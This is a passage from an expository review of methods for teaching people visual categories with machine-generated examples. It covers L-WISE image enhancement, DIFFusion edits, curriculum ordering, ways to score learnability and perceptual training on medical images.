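Counterfactual explanations are also limited because each one compares only two categories. Goyal and colleagues found that their method picked the same cell in a bird's photograph 78% of the time when they switched to another image of the same rival species, but only 42% of the time when they switched to a different rival species. Someone who has learned what separates an auklet from a cormorant may not be able to tell an auklet from a puffin. Except in the work on CMaxGrad, all of these counterfactual experiments taught and tested two species at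 a time, so a learner could answer every question correctly without knowing what an auklet looks like in general. Adding a third species to the test, with "neither" as a possible answer, would reveal this gap.

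## Altering the training images and ordering them by difficulty

Highlights show learners where to look, and a program can also show them what to look for by changing the image, for example by enlarging the spots on a moth's wings. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) trained people on images in which a neural network had exaggerated the distinguishing features. Their lessons start with easy images and strong exaggeration, and end with unaltered images of every difficulty. The test also uses unaltered images, so the method can raise scores only if what people learn from the altered images carries over to unaltered ones.

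### How a network exaggerates a category

Changes too small for people to notice can make an ordinary image classifier give the wrong answer. Its answers therefore depend partly on patterns that people don't see, and exaggerating those patterns helps a human viewer little. Talbot and colleagues avoided this problem with adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for the small change to each image that most misleads the network and trains the network to give the right label anyway. The resulting "robust" network has to rely on features that small changes can't erase, which people can usually see.

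The network gives each category a raw score, called a logit. To enhance an image *x*, the program looks for the change δ to its pixels that maximises

L_true(*x* + δ) − average of L_other(*x* + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L_true is the logit for the correct category, and L_other stands for the logits of the other categories in the lesson. Suppose a lesson covers four moth species, and a photograph scores 5 for its own species and 3, 2 and 1 for the others. The value to maximise is then 5 − 2 = 3. Raising the correct score to 7 and lowering the others to 2, 1 and 0 increases this value to 6.

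The program finds this change in small steps. At each step, it calculates how altering each pixel would affect the value, adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it fastest, and scales the total change back if it exceeds ε. The images contain 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, an ε of 8 spread evenly would alter each colour value by about 2% of its range, but the program concentrates the change where it affects the network most.

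Talbot and colleagues first tried this on animals that people already knew. Sixty-two people saw photographs for 17 milliseconds each and chose between 16 kinds of animal. They correctly identified 75% of the original photographs and 84% of those enhanced with an ε of 20. Standard tools for correcting light and contrast did not significantly change accuracy, although they changed the pixels more than the enhancements did. In another experiment, enhancements from a network without adversarial training had a negligible effect.

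The robust network's logit for the correct category also predicts how difficult an image is for people. If someone picked one correct and one incorrect response at random from the animal experiment, the correct one would come from the image with the higher logit about 72% of the time. The logit predicted difficulty better than all the earlier measures did when Talbot and colleagues combined them.

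### The lessons and their results

L-WISE ranks the images in each category by this logit. As training progresses, it introduces harder images and gradually reduces the enhancement. Training consists of eight blocks of 16 images.

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement limit ε | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of images allowed, easiest first | 10% | 25% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 85% | 100% | 100% |

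Everyone follows the same schedule, whatever mistakes they make. After 128 training images with feedback, learners sort 40 new images, chosen at random and unaltered. The control group has the same number of trials with randomly chosen, unaltered images.

Talbot and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific, an online platform for research studies, with about 30 people in most groups. One task used four similar species of moth, and another used four kinds of skin lesion, including melanoma. For both, the researchers replaced the category names with names from Greek mythology, assigned at random for each person. In the third task, participants had to tell benign colon polyps from a precancerous kind. The table gives test accuracy and the margin above chance.

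| | Moths | Skin lesions | Colon tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Control group | 47% | 38% | about 64% |
| L-WISE group | 60% | 47% | 68% |
| Margin above chance, in points | 22 → 35 | 13 → 22 | 14 → 18 |
| Relative increase in margin | 58% | 72% | 33% |
| Reduction in training time | 20% | 23% | 22% |

All the differences in accuracy were statistically significant, though the evidence was weakest for colon tissue (p = 0.023). The relative increases look more impressive than the scores. The 72% increase on skin lesions is a gain of nine points, and people were still wrong more than half the time. The moth test was also narrow, because the researchers had only ten test photographs of each species.

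The number of trials was fixed, so training took less time because people answered faster. People in the control groups were also more likely to withdraw. In the moth task, six of the nine people who withdrew were in the control group and only one was in the L-WISE group. If struggling participants were the most likely to withdraw, the control scores are slightly too high and L-WISE helped more than the table shows.

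### Which parts of L-WISE helped

Talbot and colleagues ran versions of the moth and skin lesion lessons with some parts removed to separate the effects of enhancing images, choosing easier ones and ordering them. In two of these versions, they chose or enhanced the images for the first six blocks and then shuffled them.

| Training images | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered | 47% | 38% |
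| Enhanced, with the enhancement fading | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
| Easier images, getting harder | 49% | 44% |
| Easier images, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| L-WISE | 60% | 47% |

Enhancement alone raised scores by 11 points on the moths and 7 on the skin lesions. Shuffling the same images reduced these gains to 6 points and 1 point, so a large part of the benefit depended on seeing the strongest exaggeration first. Easier images were at least as useful in random order as in order of increasing difficulty, and on the moths, people who saw the shuffled images did significantly better.

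The full method scored only two points higher than the best partial versions in each task, a difference that was not significant. But combining enhancement with easier images shortened training by a further 5–6%. Talbot and colleagues suggest that the two parts overlap because both give learners images with clear features and few distractions.

Even the shuffled group saw easier images first and images that were harder on average later. In the first six blocks, the average image in the easier-images groups was at about the 24th percentile for difficulty, compared with the 50th for random selection. The last two blocks contained unaltered images of every difficulty. The experiment shows that difficulty didn't need to increase gradually within the first six blocks, but it doesn't show what would happen if the hard images came first.

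The success of easy images seems to conflict with the success of MaxGrad, which picks the images that its simulated student gets most badly wrong. Lesson length may explain some of this. MaxGrad's learners saw 20 images, too few to include many near-duplicates of a typical butterfly, while L-WISE's learners saw 128.

### When it helps to start with easy examples

Psychologists had studied exaggerated examples long before L-WISE, under the name "fading". *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?* (Pashler and Mozer, 2012) compared students who started with exaggerated differences to students who practised on the difficult version throughout. Both groups took the same difficult test.

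When the students knew which feature to attend to, fading made the training easier but had little effect on test scores. After learning to tell slightly long tones from slightly short ones, the fading group scored 67.8% and the other group 66.1%. Two experiments with line lengths also showed no significant difference.

The result changed when students had to find the feature for themselves. Their task was to sort cartoon demons into two types that differed only in the height of their horns, while the eyes, the shade of the head and the presence of a nose varied at random. Students who first trained on demons with exaggerated horns scored 69.0% on the test. Those who trained only on the difficult version scored 49.0% after 480 demons, which is no better than guessing.

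This fits the results of L-WISE, since photographs of moths vary in many irrelevant ways and novices have to learn which details matter, so strong exaggeration is most useful at the start, before people have settled on the wrong detail. But the benefit may not last. In another of Pashler and Mozer's experiments, fading helped people learn to judge how vivid a colour was while its hue and brightness varied, but the advantage disappeared once they stopped receiving feedback.

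The evidence on ordering unaltered images is more mixed. In *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images*, Roads, Xu and colleagues (2018) taught 62 students to recognise melanoma from 96 photographs, each shown four times. Half the students started with the easiest images and half with the hardest. Both groups improved, with no significant difference in their scores immediately after training. Two weeks later, the students who had started with easy images had forgotten less about easy and medium images, but not about hard ones. The order of unaltered images also made little difference in the L-WISE skin lesion results.

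Some categories are easier to learn when training starts with difficult examples. Spiering and Ashby (2008), in *Initial Training with Difficult Items Facilitates Information-Integration but not Rule-Based Category Learning*, found this for striped patterns whose category depended on the width and angle of the stripes together. Roads and colleagues explain that the hard patterns may have forced people to abandon simple rules about one feature. The order made no difference when people could state the rule in words.

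The opposite order can work better when a rule has exceptions. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort eight cartoon bugs into "good" and "bad". One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. Everyone saw each bug equally often in total over 240 trials, but as the trials went on, the exceptions became more common for one group, less common for another and stayed equally common for a third.

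At the end, 65% of the people who saw the exceptions mostly late had learned both the rule and its exceptions, compared with 44% of those who saw a steady mixture and 19% of those who saw the exceptions mostly early. Rubruck and colleagues argue that learners start by ignoring features the simple rule doesn't need, and that gradually adding exceptions makes them notice these features again. Recent practice may also have helped, because the group that did best saw the most exceptions just before the test. But recent practice can't fully explain the result, because this group also did better than the steady-mixture group on the bugs that followed the rule, even though it had seen fewer of them towards the end.

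Hughes and Thomas (2021), in their review *Visual category learning*, conclude that no technique for teaching categories is always best. This is a problem for experimenters who want to teach a neural network's concept, because the right order for the images depends on the structure of a rule that nobody can state. They could at least test whether the order caused a poor score by showing the same images to another group in random order.

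### Turning one category into another

L-WISE makes a moth look more like its own species, whereas the method in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) makes a picture look like the other category. DIFFusion generates a new image, unlike the counterfactual explanations that swap regions between two photographs, so a learner can watch a monarch gradually turn into a viceroy in the same pose.

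DIFFusion uses a diffusion model, a program that generates a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. A list of numbers guides this process by describing what the picture should contain. These descriptions come from CLIP, a network that represents the content of images in a form that can be compared with text. For a given photograph, DIFFusion first works out the noise from which the diffusion model would recreate it. It then changes the description:

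new description = *c* + ω × (average of the target category − average of the original category)

Here *c* is the photograph's own description and ω sets the strength of the change. Finally, the model generates a picture from the same noise but with the new description. The noise preserves the pose and most other details, and the new description changes the features that differ on average between the two categories. The program can also skip some of the early steps to keep the result closer to the original.

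The method doesn't require anyone to name the differences or find matching pairs of photographs. For most of the collections, using more than about 50 images per category didn't bring the edits any closer to the originals. The butterflies and retinal scans also required extra training of the diffusion model. This training raised the share of edited images that changed the answer of a group of three classifiers from 31% to 100% for butterflies and from about half to 98% for retinas.

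Chiquier and colleagues tested the method on people using two pairs of categories: monarch and viceroy butterflies, and two types of simulated black hole. The black hole images show hot gas under two assumptions about magnetic fields, known as MAD and SANE. Student volunteers with no knowledge of either subject studied for three minutes and then labelled 50 images. One group of ten spent the whole time on labelled images. Two other groups of ten spent one minute on labelled images and two minutes on videos of images changing category. One of these groups saw videos made with DIFFusion, and the other saw videos made with the best competing method. The table gives average accuracy and the standard deviation between people.

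| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 78.6% ± 13.7 | 61.6% ± 22.8 |
| Videos from the competing method | 77.2% ± 11.5 | 62.8% ± 16.8 |
| Videos from DIFFusion | 90.8% ± 4.8 | 87.8% ± 10.4 |

DIFFusion's advantage over labelled images is about 2.7 standard errors for the black holes and 3.3 for the butterflies, so it is unlikely to be due to chance even with such small groups. People who watched the competing method's videos also saw each image change into the other category, but they learned no more than people who saw only labelled images. The content of the edits must therefore have mattered, not just the movement or the pairing.

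The competing method's edited butterfly images also changed the classifiers' answer every time, so changing a classifier's answer is a poor guide to whether an edit will teach people anything. Chiquier and colleagues report that the competing methods did not add the black line that crosses a viceroy's wings, which may be why those methods' videos helped so little.

The researchers used DIFFusion to edit scans of healthy retinas and of retinas with drusen, small deposits that show up as bumps in a cross-section. DIFFusion could flatten the bumps or add them. The researchers did not run a teaching experiment with retinal scans, so this shows only that the edits look right to classifiers and to the researchers.

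The black holes come closest to a category that people could not already describe. According to Chiquier and colleagues, the videos drew attention to two differences that experts had not identified. SANE images have more uniform wisps of gas, and MAD images have a more prominent bright ring. The researchers didn't test whether participants used these features. People who saw only labelled images scored 78.6% after three minutes, so people could see much of the difference without any editing.

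### Caricature, lost variety and bias

Altered images may teach people to look for exaggerated features and miss the subtler real ones. Talbot and colleagues suspect this happened in a pilot experiment with skin lesions, in which they started with an ε of 20 and reduced it steadily. Accuracy fell suddenly when the enhancement stopped, and the learners did not do significantly better than the control group on the test. The researchers lowered the starting value to 8 for the main experiments.

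DIFFusion may also exaggerate the differences between classes. Setting ω to 1 would turn the description of an average monarch into that of an average viceroy. Chiquier and colleagues used 2 for the butterflies and black holes, which moves the description twice as far, past the average viceroy, although the retained noise limits how much the picture itself changes. Testing people on unaltered images helps check that they can classify real cases, not just exaggerated ones.

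Overall accuracy is less likely to reveal that learners have missed the variety within a category. Talbot and colleagues found that strong enhancement tends to turn all benign moles into smooth, uniform blobs. This shows how they differ from melanomas, which often have irregular borders, but real benign moles vary much more. Choosing easy images carries the same risk, because the easiest 10% may all look alike. Suppose a test includes 100 benign moles, of which 90 are smooth and 10 are irregular. Someone who has learned that every smooth mole is benign and every irregular one is melanoma will label the 90 correctly and mistake the other 10 for melanomas. Scoring typical and unusual cases separately would reveal this error.

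Enhancement can also add or remove whole objects. In one photograph of an antelope, the program produced something like a second antelope in the foreground. In another, it blurred or almost erased some buffalo behind the antelope. An added antelope does no harm to people who know what antelopes look like, but a novice cannot tell an added sign of disease from a real one.

Bias in the image collection is harder to detect because the test images usually come from the same collection. Most of the skin lesions in L-WISE were on pale skin. Talbot and colleagues warn that enhancing a melanoma could make it look more like a typical melanoma on pale skin, and so teach people to miss the disease on darker skin. Their test could not have shown this because its images came from the same collection. Chiquier and colleagues saw a similar problem when they used DIFFusion to turn images of one grass species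 into images of another. One species grows in dry places and the other in humid ones, and the edits changed the background more than the plant. Such edits are useful only if the aim is to teach people the answers of a model that relies on the background.

### Whose concept the altered images show

Both methods were tested with the true labels, so neither taught the concept of a particular model. DIFFusion edits images along the difference between the average CLIP embeddings of two categories, and classifiers were used only to help select the results. An experimenter could instead average the embeddings of the images that a model puts in each category, including its mistakes. The edits would then show how the two groups differ, but the model might use some other difference to tell them apart.

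L-WISE exaggerates what a robust network responds to, and Talbot and colleagues chose that network because it resembles human vision. If the concept under study belongs to an ordinary network, the robust one may reach similar answers by different means. High scores after L-WISE would then show that people can learn the robust network's version of the category, which is probably easier to learn. Using the ordinary network to enhance the images would not solve this problem, because people barely respond to the changes it makes.

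The two networks may differ most on subtle features. Talbot and colleagues found that their networks could not learn to classify moths, skin lesions or colon tissue with the strength of adversarial training that had worked best for everyday animals, so they used a weaker form. Training a network to ignore small changes can apparently make it ignore small differences that matter. A faint texture that a medical model has learned to use could therefore be lost before teaching begins.

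L-WISE's measure of difficulty also pushes conflict images towards the end of the lesson, because an image that the model mislabels has a low logit for its true category and so counts as hard. Ranking images by the logit for the model's own answer would move some of them earlier. But introducing them gradually might still be best if people treat them as Rubruck's participants treated the exceptional bugs.

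An experimenter can partly check whether the altered images suit the model under study by running them through it. If the model's confidence in the intended category rises steadily as the enhancement gets stronger, it responds to at least some of the same features as the network used to alter the images. If its confidence stays flat, the enhancement is exaggerating features that the model doesn't use.

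## Scoring how learnable a concept is

After a lesson, the experimenter has to turn a record of right and wrong answers into a measure of how learnable the concept is. There are at least six ways to do this, and they can rank the same concepts differently. In the moth experiment by Talbot and colleagues, the control group trained on 128 random, unaltered photographs of four species. The table shows the six measures for that group, assuming for illustration that a model sorts 85% of the same test images correctly.

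| Score | Calculation | Moth control group |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Share of test images sorted correctly | 47% |
| Margin above chance | Accuracy − chance | 47 − 25 = 22 points |
| Share of the model's margin recovered | (Learner − chance) / (model − chance) | 22 / 60 = 37% |
| Examples needed | Training images before accuracy reaches a set level, such as 60% | More than 128 |
| Slope of the learning curve | Gain in accuracy per training image | 22 / 128 = 0.17 points |
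| Retention | Margin on a later test / margin straight after training | Needs a second test |

Final accuracy is a poor way to compare tasks with different numbers of categories, because guessing gives a higher score when there are fewer categories. The control group for colon tissue scored about 64%, compared with 47% on the moths, but guessing would have given 50% on the two kinds of tissue and 25% on the moths. People therefore beat guessing by 14 points out of a possible 50 on the tissue, or 28%, and by 22 out of 75 on the moths, or 29%. In both tasks, they did about as well as if they had known between a quarter and a third of the answers and guessed the rest.

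However, people usually have partial knowledge of an answer. Someone who can rule out two of the four moths but cannot tell the other two apart will score 50% without reliably identifying any species. Breaking scores down by species helps to reveal this. The moth control group recognised 57% of the photographs of one species but only 36% of those of another, though Talbot and colleagues warn that their groups were too small to compare species reliably.

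The share of the model's margin that people recover depends on the model as well as the learner. If the model scored 95%, the same people would have recovered 31% of its margin, and if it scored 65%, they would have recovered 55%. A concept can therefore look more learnable because the model is worse at it. When the target is the model's own answers, the model always matches the target, so the ceiling is 100% and the share falls to 29%. When the target is the true labels, the ceiling may be lower. Seven pathologists labelled the colon images and the majority vote became the label, so on some images three of the seven would have disagreed with it.

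Retention is also a ratio, so it can be high when people have learned little. People whose margin falls from 35 points to 21 after a week have kept 60% of it, while people whose margin falls from 10 points to 9 have kept 90% but know less. Few teaching experiments include a delayed test. Of the studies in earlier sections, only those by Jacoby and by Roads tested people again, after one and two weeks.

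### Thirteen points or 58%

L-WISE raised accuracy on the moths from 47% to 60%. Here are five correct descriptions of that result:

| Description | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 60 − 47 | 13 points |
| Relative gain in accuracy | 13 / 47 | 28% |
| Relative gain in margin above chance | 13 / 22 | 58%, using unrounded scores |
| Reduction in errors | 13 / 53 | 25% |
| Change in share of the model's margin | 22 / 60 → 35 / 60 | 37% → 58% |

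The two 58% figures match by coincidence. The paper's abstract reports accuracy gains of 33–72% over its three tasks, but these are relative gains in the margin. Accuracy rose by 7–28% in relative terms.

The relative gain in margin is most misleading when the control group has learned almost nothing. If chance is 25%, the control group scores 27%, and the other group scores 30%, the margin has grown by 150%, but the second group still gets seven in ten answers wrong. The 35-point margin that people reached with the better lesson is a more useful measure of how learnable the moths are.

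### Examples needed and the learning curve

The number of examples people need to learn a concept is the closest practical equivalent of Goldman and Kearns's teaching dimension, but it depends on how much accuracy the experimenter requires. Suppose people reach 60% on concept A after 20 images and never improve, while on concept B they reach 50% after 20 images and 80% after 200. A needs fewer examples than B if the experimenter requires 55%, but people never learn A if the requirement is 75%.

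Luck can make a learner seem to have reached the required level. Someone who guesses between two categories will take 30 trials on average to get four correct answers in a row. Leaving out people who never reach the required level makes a concept look easier than it is, so the experimenter should report how many succeeded as well as how long they took.

The slope has a similar weakness because it depends on the length of the lesson. A person who gains 20 points from the first 20 images and nothing from the next 108 has an average slope of 1 point per image after 20 images and 0.16 after all 128. A full learning curve would show where she stopped improving.

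To draw such a curve, the experimenter has to test people after different amounts of training. Singla and colleagues used a separate group for each length of lesson, so each point on the curve required another 30 to 60 workers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a design that needs fewer people, also used by Colin and colleagues, in which everyone takes three seven-image tests, one after every five training images. Each person contributes three points to the curve, but seven answers are too few to measure one person's progress. If someone's true accuracy is 65%, their score on seven images has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so only the group's average is precise enough to use.

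Recording accuracy during training takes no extra work, but the result depends on which images the teacher picks. Suppose a learner gets 90% of easy images and 40% of hard ones right at the start of a lesson, and 95% and 50% at the end. If the lesson moves from easy images to hard ones, her training accuracy falls from 90% to 50% even though she has improved on both. The L-WISE groups' training accuracy also declined, after an initial rise, as the images became harder and the enhancement faded.

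A single image can distort the curve when everyone sees the same sequence. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, the fourth Chinese character that EXPLAIN chose was so unusual that the vast majority of learners misidentified it, and average accuracy dropped at that point. Repeated images inflate the curve, as they did when Johns and colleagues kept showing the central image of each category.

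Speed is also a poor substitute for test accuracy. People trained on the central images took 4.7 seconds per test image, about the same as the group taught by the best algorithm, but scored 15 points lower. Johns and colleagues suggest that the lower-scoring group's quick answers may reflect false confidence.

### How precise the scores are

Suppose an experiment has two groups of 40 people, each person sorts 20 test images, and average accuracy is near 65%. Scores vary because some people learn more than others, and also because a score on 20 images is partly luck. If people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between the groups is approximately

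√[(2/40) × (0.15² + 0.65 × 0.35 / 20)] = √[0.05 × (0.0225 + 0.0114)] ≈ 0.041

or about 4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 8 points either side of the observed difference. The EXPLAIN experiments had groups and tests of about this size. The three-point gain on butterflies is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 11, while the 21-point gain on retinal scans corresponds to a range of 13 to 29.

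The 15 points are an assumption. Adding the chance variation of a 20-image test gives a standard deviation of about 18 points in people's scores. The p-values that Johns and colleagues report imply 18 or 19 points if each method had about 120 participants, though this includes differences between their four image sets. Chiquier and colleagues found standard deviations from 4.8 to 22.8 points on a 50-image test. The smallest was in a group that averaged 91%, which left little room for people to differ, and the largest in a group that averaged 62%.

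Adding people improves precision more than adding questions. Doubling the test to 40 images lowers the standard error from 4.1 to 3.8 points, while doubling each group to 80 people lowers it to 2.9. The number of people needed rises steeply as the expected gain shrinks:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of scores / expected gain)²

Talbot and colleagues expected a gain of 10 points with a standard deviation of 10, so they needed at least 16 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. They aimed for 30. If the standard deviation is 18 points, the same chance of detecting a 10-point gain requires about 50 people per group, and a three-point gain requires nearly 600.

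The p-value of 0.023 for L-WISE on colon tissue is close to what would be expected from 30 people giving 40 answers each if every answer were independent, as Hunziker and colleagues assumed for German words. If people's scores varied by 10 points, as in the pilot experiments, the difference would be about 1.7 standard errors and the p-value would be nearer 0.08.

An experiment that is too small to show which of two teaching methods is better can still show that people learned the concept. In the example with 40 people, one group's average has a standard error of about 3 points. If the task has five categories, chance is 20%, so an average of 65% is 45 points above chance, or about 15 standard errors. The standard error covers only variation between people and randomness in their individual answers. If everyone sees the same few test images, recruiting more people will not show whether the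 result holds for other images.

### How long people train

The experiments differ greatly in how much training they give before the test.

| Experiment | Training | Average images per category | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues | 1–9 images | Up to 4.5 | 10 or 16 |
| Johns and colleagues | 9–15 images | 3 | 30–50 |
| *Sparks of Explainability* | 15 images | 7.5 | 21, in three tests |
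| *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* | 20 images | 4–7 | 20 |
| Chiquier and colleagues | 3 minutes | Not fixed | 50 |
| Talbot and colleagues | 128 images | 32 or 64 | 40 |

Even the longest of these lessons is short compared with those in perceptual learning research, where Jacoby's participants needed about 350 trials to learn 22 faces and had 500 to learn ten kinds of skin lesion. A concept on which people score 65% after seeing four images per category is very different from one on which they reach that score after seeing 64.

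Published sessions are short partly because many of these researchers wanted to train crowdworkers quickly and worried that they would quit. Johns and colleagues tried lessons of more than 40 images, with tests at regular intervals, but participants became bored and frustrated and tended to drop out. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* acknowledges that longer lessons would probably raise scores, but notes that people's attention is limited. Cost is another reason to keep sessions short. Participants in *Sparks of Explainability* received $1.40 for five to eight minutes.

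Lessons can be longer than 40 images, though. The participants in the longer lessons complained about an enforced delay, and the extra tests made the sessions even longer. In the moth experiment, people sorted 168 images in total, and only nine withdrew, while roughly 210 finished. Talbot and colleagues paid at least the equivalent of $15 an hour and added bonuses for high test scores. An experimenter who finds that people cannot learn a concept in 20 images could try 128 before calling it hard to learn.

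### Whose answers count

Excluding careless participants can change a score as much as a better teaching method does. If 80 people try hard and average 60% on a four-way task, and another 20 click at random and average 25%, the overall score is 53%, and excluding the random clickers raises it to 60%. Talbot and colleagues checked for careless participants by occasionally showing pictures of a circle or triangle, and analysed only people who identified at least 90% of them correctly. This is a fair way to exclude people because recognising these shapes doesn't depend on how well someone learns about moths.

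Other filters are more likely to bias the results. Talbot and colleagues also required participants to learn to tell two turtle species apart and get at least seven of eight test answers right. Someone guessing would pass only about 4% of the time, but the requirement also excludes slow learners, so the moth scores apply to people who had already learned an easier category. Johns and colleagues' three-second minimum for test answers could affect their groups unequally. People taught by the best algorithm averaged 4.7 seconds and those taught in a fixed order averaged 6.2, so the minimum was more likely to exclude fast but careful learners from the first group.

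Withdrawals can also distort a comparison, though sometimes a calculation shows that the possible error is small. If the six people who left the moth control group of about 60 had all stayed and scored at chance, the group's average would have fallen from 47% to 45%. Withdrawals may also be a sign that a task is difficult. Of the 13 people who left the skin lesion task, ten came from the two groups with the lowest test scores and none from the full L-WISE group.

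Bonuses can affect scores by changing how hard people try. Singla and colleagues paid a bonus to the best 10% in each group, so workers with a poor teacher had the same chance of winning as workers with a good one. Johns and colleagues paid one to everyone who passed a fixed score, so people who found the lesson confusing might have decided they couldn't earn it and stopped trying. That would make the teaching method look worse than it was.

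An untaught group is essential when people may already know something about the categories. When Singla and colleagues taught people to tell butterflies from moths, at least 15 points of any margin above chance did not come from the lesson. Random names, like the Greek ones for the four moth species, remove much of this problem. Chance is a less reliable baseline for the colon images, because the labels "benign" and "malignant" may have led people to look for what they imagined cancer looks like.

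### A minimum report

No single score is enough, but an experimenter can give readers the information they need to calculate most of the scores. The table lists six things to report, with the L-WISE group in the moth experiment as an example.

| Item | What to report | Moth experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whether the correct answers are the true labels or the model's, and what names people saw | True species, with random Greek names |
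| Teacher | How the program chose, altered and explained the images, and whether it adapted to answers | Easier, enhanced images first, on a fixed schedule |
| Dose | Number of images, repetitions and time | 128 training images in about 11 minutes |
| Curve | Accuracy on new, unaltered images after different amounts of training, and again after some days | 60% on one test straight after training |
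| Ceiling | Accuracy of the model, and if possible of experts, on the same test images | 85% for the model, assumed here for illustration |
| Controls | Scores of people with no teaching and with random images, plus exclusions and withdrawals | 25% from guessing, 47% with random images |

The experimenter should also publish each person's score, because very different groups can have the same average. With two categories, an average of 75% could mean that everyone learned a partial rule, or that half the people learned the concept perfectly and the other half were guessing. In the second case the concept is learnable, and the experimenter should next find out why the lesson failed for half the group.

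## What training in radiology and other trades shows can be taught by example

A low score after twenty images is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on difficult categories with much more practice. Medical imaging offers a comparison, because several research groups have trained complete novices on hundreds of X-rays or scans, with feedback after each answer. Some also gave radiologists the same kind of test.

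Most of these studies report d′ ("d prime"), which measures how well people tell two categories apart, whichever answer they tend to favour:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A person's hit rate is the share of diseased images they call diseased, and their false-alarm rate is the share of healthy images they call diseased. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 25% becomes −0.674, 50% becomes 0 and 75% becomes 0.674. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0, and someone with 75% hits and 25% false alarms has a d′ of 0.674 − (−0.674) ≈ 1.35.

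The table summarises three of the studies. Where the researchers reported only d′, the table shows the accuracy of someone with that d′ who favours neither answer.

| | Hip fractures | Appendicitis | Lung tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 200–1,280 X-rays in one or two days | 800 CT images over five days | 720 pairs of X-rays over four days |
| Accuracy before training | 56% | Assumed to be 50% | About 50% |
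| Accuracy on new images afterwards | Below first- and second-year residents | 72% | 63–69% |
| Radiologists | About 90% | Over 90% | Not tested |

### Hips, appendixes and lungs

*Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* (Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues, 2017) reports six experiments, each with 22 to 25 people, mostly undergraduates. Participants judged whether each X-ray showed a fracture. After a mistake, they saw the image again with arrows pointing to any fracture. More training generally led to higher scores on new images, but even after 1,280 X-rays the average novice did worse than residents with about a year's experience.

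The study is better known for its estimate that its best students, the top five people in each experiment, could match radiologists in under an hour. The researchers picked these students by their scores on the first half of the test and scored them on the second, so luck in the first half did not inflate their scores. By interpolating between experiments, they estimated that such people would need 1,121 images to match a group of five radiologists. They put the time needed at 52 minutes, which is 1,121 times the average of 2.77 seconds spent reading an image, so it may leave out the time spent on feedback. They also excluded nine people who never scored above chance, on the grounds that they weren't engaged, though some may have tried and failed to learn.

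People who saw 320 X-rays twice did as well as people who saw 640 different ones. But people who trained only on 62 difficult X-rays, four times each, did worse than people who saw 200 random ones. Methods like MaxGrad that favour images a simulated student gets wrong might therefore also teach worse than random selection, although MaxGrad updates its choices as the student learns.

Appendicitis was harder to learn. *Perceptual Learning of Appendicitis Diagnosis in Radiological Images* (Johnston, Ji and colleagues, 2020) used a single slice from each patient's CT scan, chosen by a radiologist to show the appendix as clearly as possible. Forty-nine undergraduates first watched a ten-minute slideshow about normal and inflamed appendixes. They then judged the same 160 images once a day for five days. After each answer, an arrow marked the appendix. Their final d′ was 0.97 on these images and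 1.18 on 40 new ones, so there is no sign that they had merely memorised the pictures. They also did better than chance on images flipped upside down or left to right. The radiologists' d′ was 2.91. Because the analysis assumed that novices started at zero, it cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the slideshow.

Another 14 undergraduates had the same slideshow, images and number of trials, but no arrows to show them which grey shape was the appendix. They were told whether they were right, but their d′ reached only 0.33 on the training images and 0.52 on new ones, and the second figure was not significantly above zero.

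Sha, Toh and colleagues trained 60 people to find lung tumours using pairs of chest X-rays (*Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, 2020). Participants picked the X-ray with the tumour, clicked where they thought the tumour was, and saw both correct answers. In the test, they judged one image at a time. On new images, the average d′ rose from about zero to between 0.66 and 1.01, depending on the group.

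People did not learn to see the subtlest tumours. They reported cancer in 41% of new X-rays with these tumours and in 41% of healthy ones, compared with 66% of those with the most obvious tumours. Averaged over all the tumours, these rates imply a d′ of only about 0.4, so it is less certain how much people improved than that they improved at all.

Sha and colleagues also tested people on parts of images. When the tumour had been cut out, participants could still classify X-rays they had trained on, apparently from incidental details such as a darker rib cage, but not new ones. They did poorly when they saw only a tight square around the tumour, and significantly better when the square was twice as wide. They seem to have learned how a tumour contrasts with the tissue around it. A highlight that hides everything except the tumour could remove that contrast.

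### Training people until they reach a set level

Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, taught people to recognise breast cancer in mammograms. The title suggests that a neural network did the teaching, but no network chose or explained the images. Hegdé uses "deep learning" for what the people did, which was to pick up a visual pattern from many labelled examples. (Other researchers have trained pigeons on medical images in a similar way.)

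Hegdé showed fourteen people mammograms in blocks of 48. Half showed cancer, and the other half showed benign abnormalities suspicious enough for doctors to call the patient back. A sound followed each correct answer. Training continued until a person's d′ was at least 1.35 for three blocks in a row. This took 24.7 blocks on average, or about 1,190 images, and ranged from 12 to 39 blocks. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* puts the amount of training at roughly 600 cases, which agrees with this because each breast appeared in two views. After training, everyone did significantly better on images that Hegdé had set aside for testing.

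All 14 succeeded partly because the count excludes people who withdrew. Four people left the study's experiments early, and all were below the required level when they left. Hegdé also describes these cancers as relatively easy to see.

Eleven other people could look at each mammogram again after answering, with the suspicious region outlined. They needed about 715 images, 40% fewer than the first group. But they also had a much sharper screen, so the outlines may explain only part of the difference. A third version, which added the diagnosis, had four participants. The paper reports that they took 10 blocks on average and that they each took between 9 and 22, but these figures cannot both be right.

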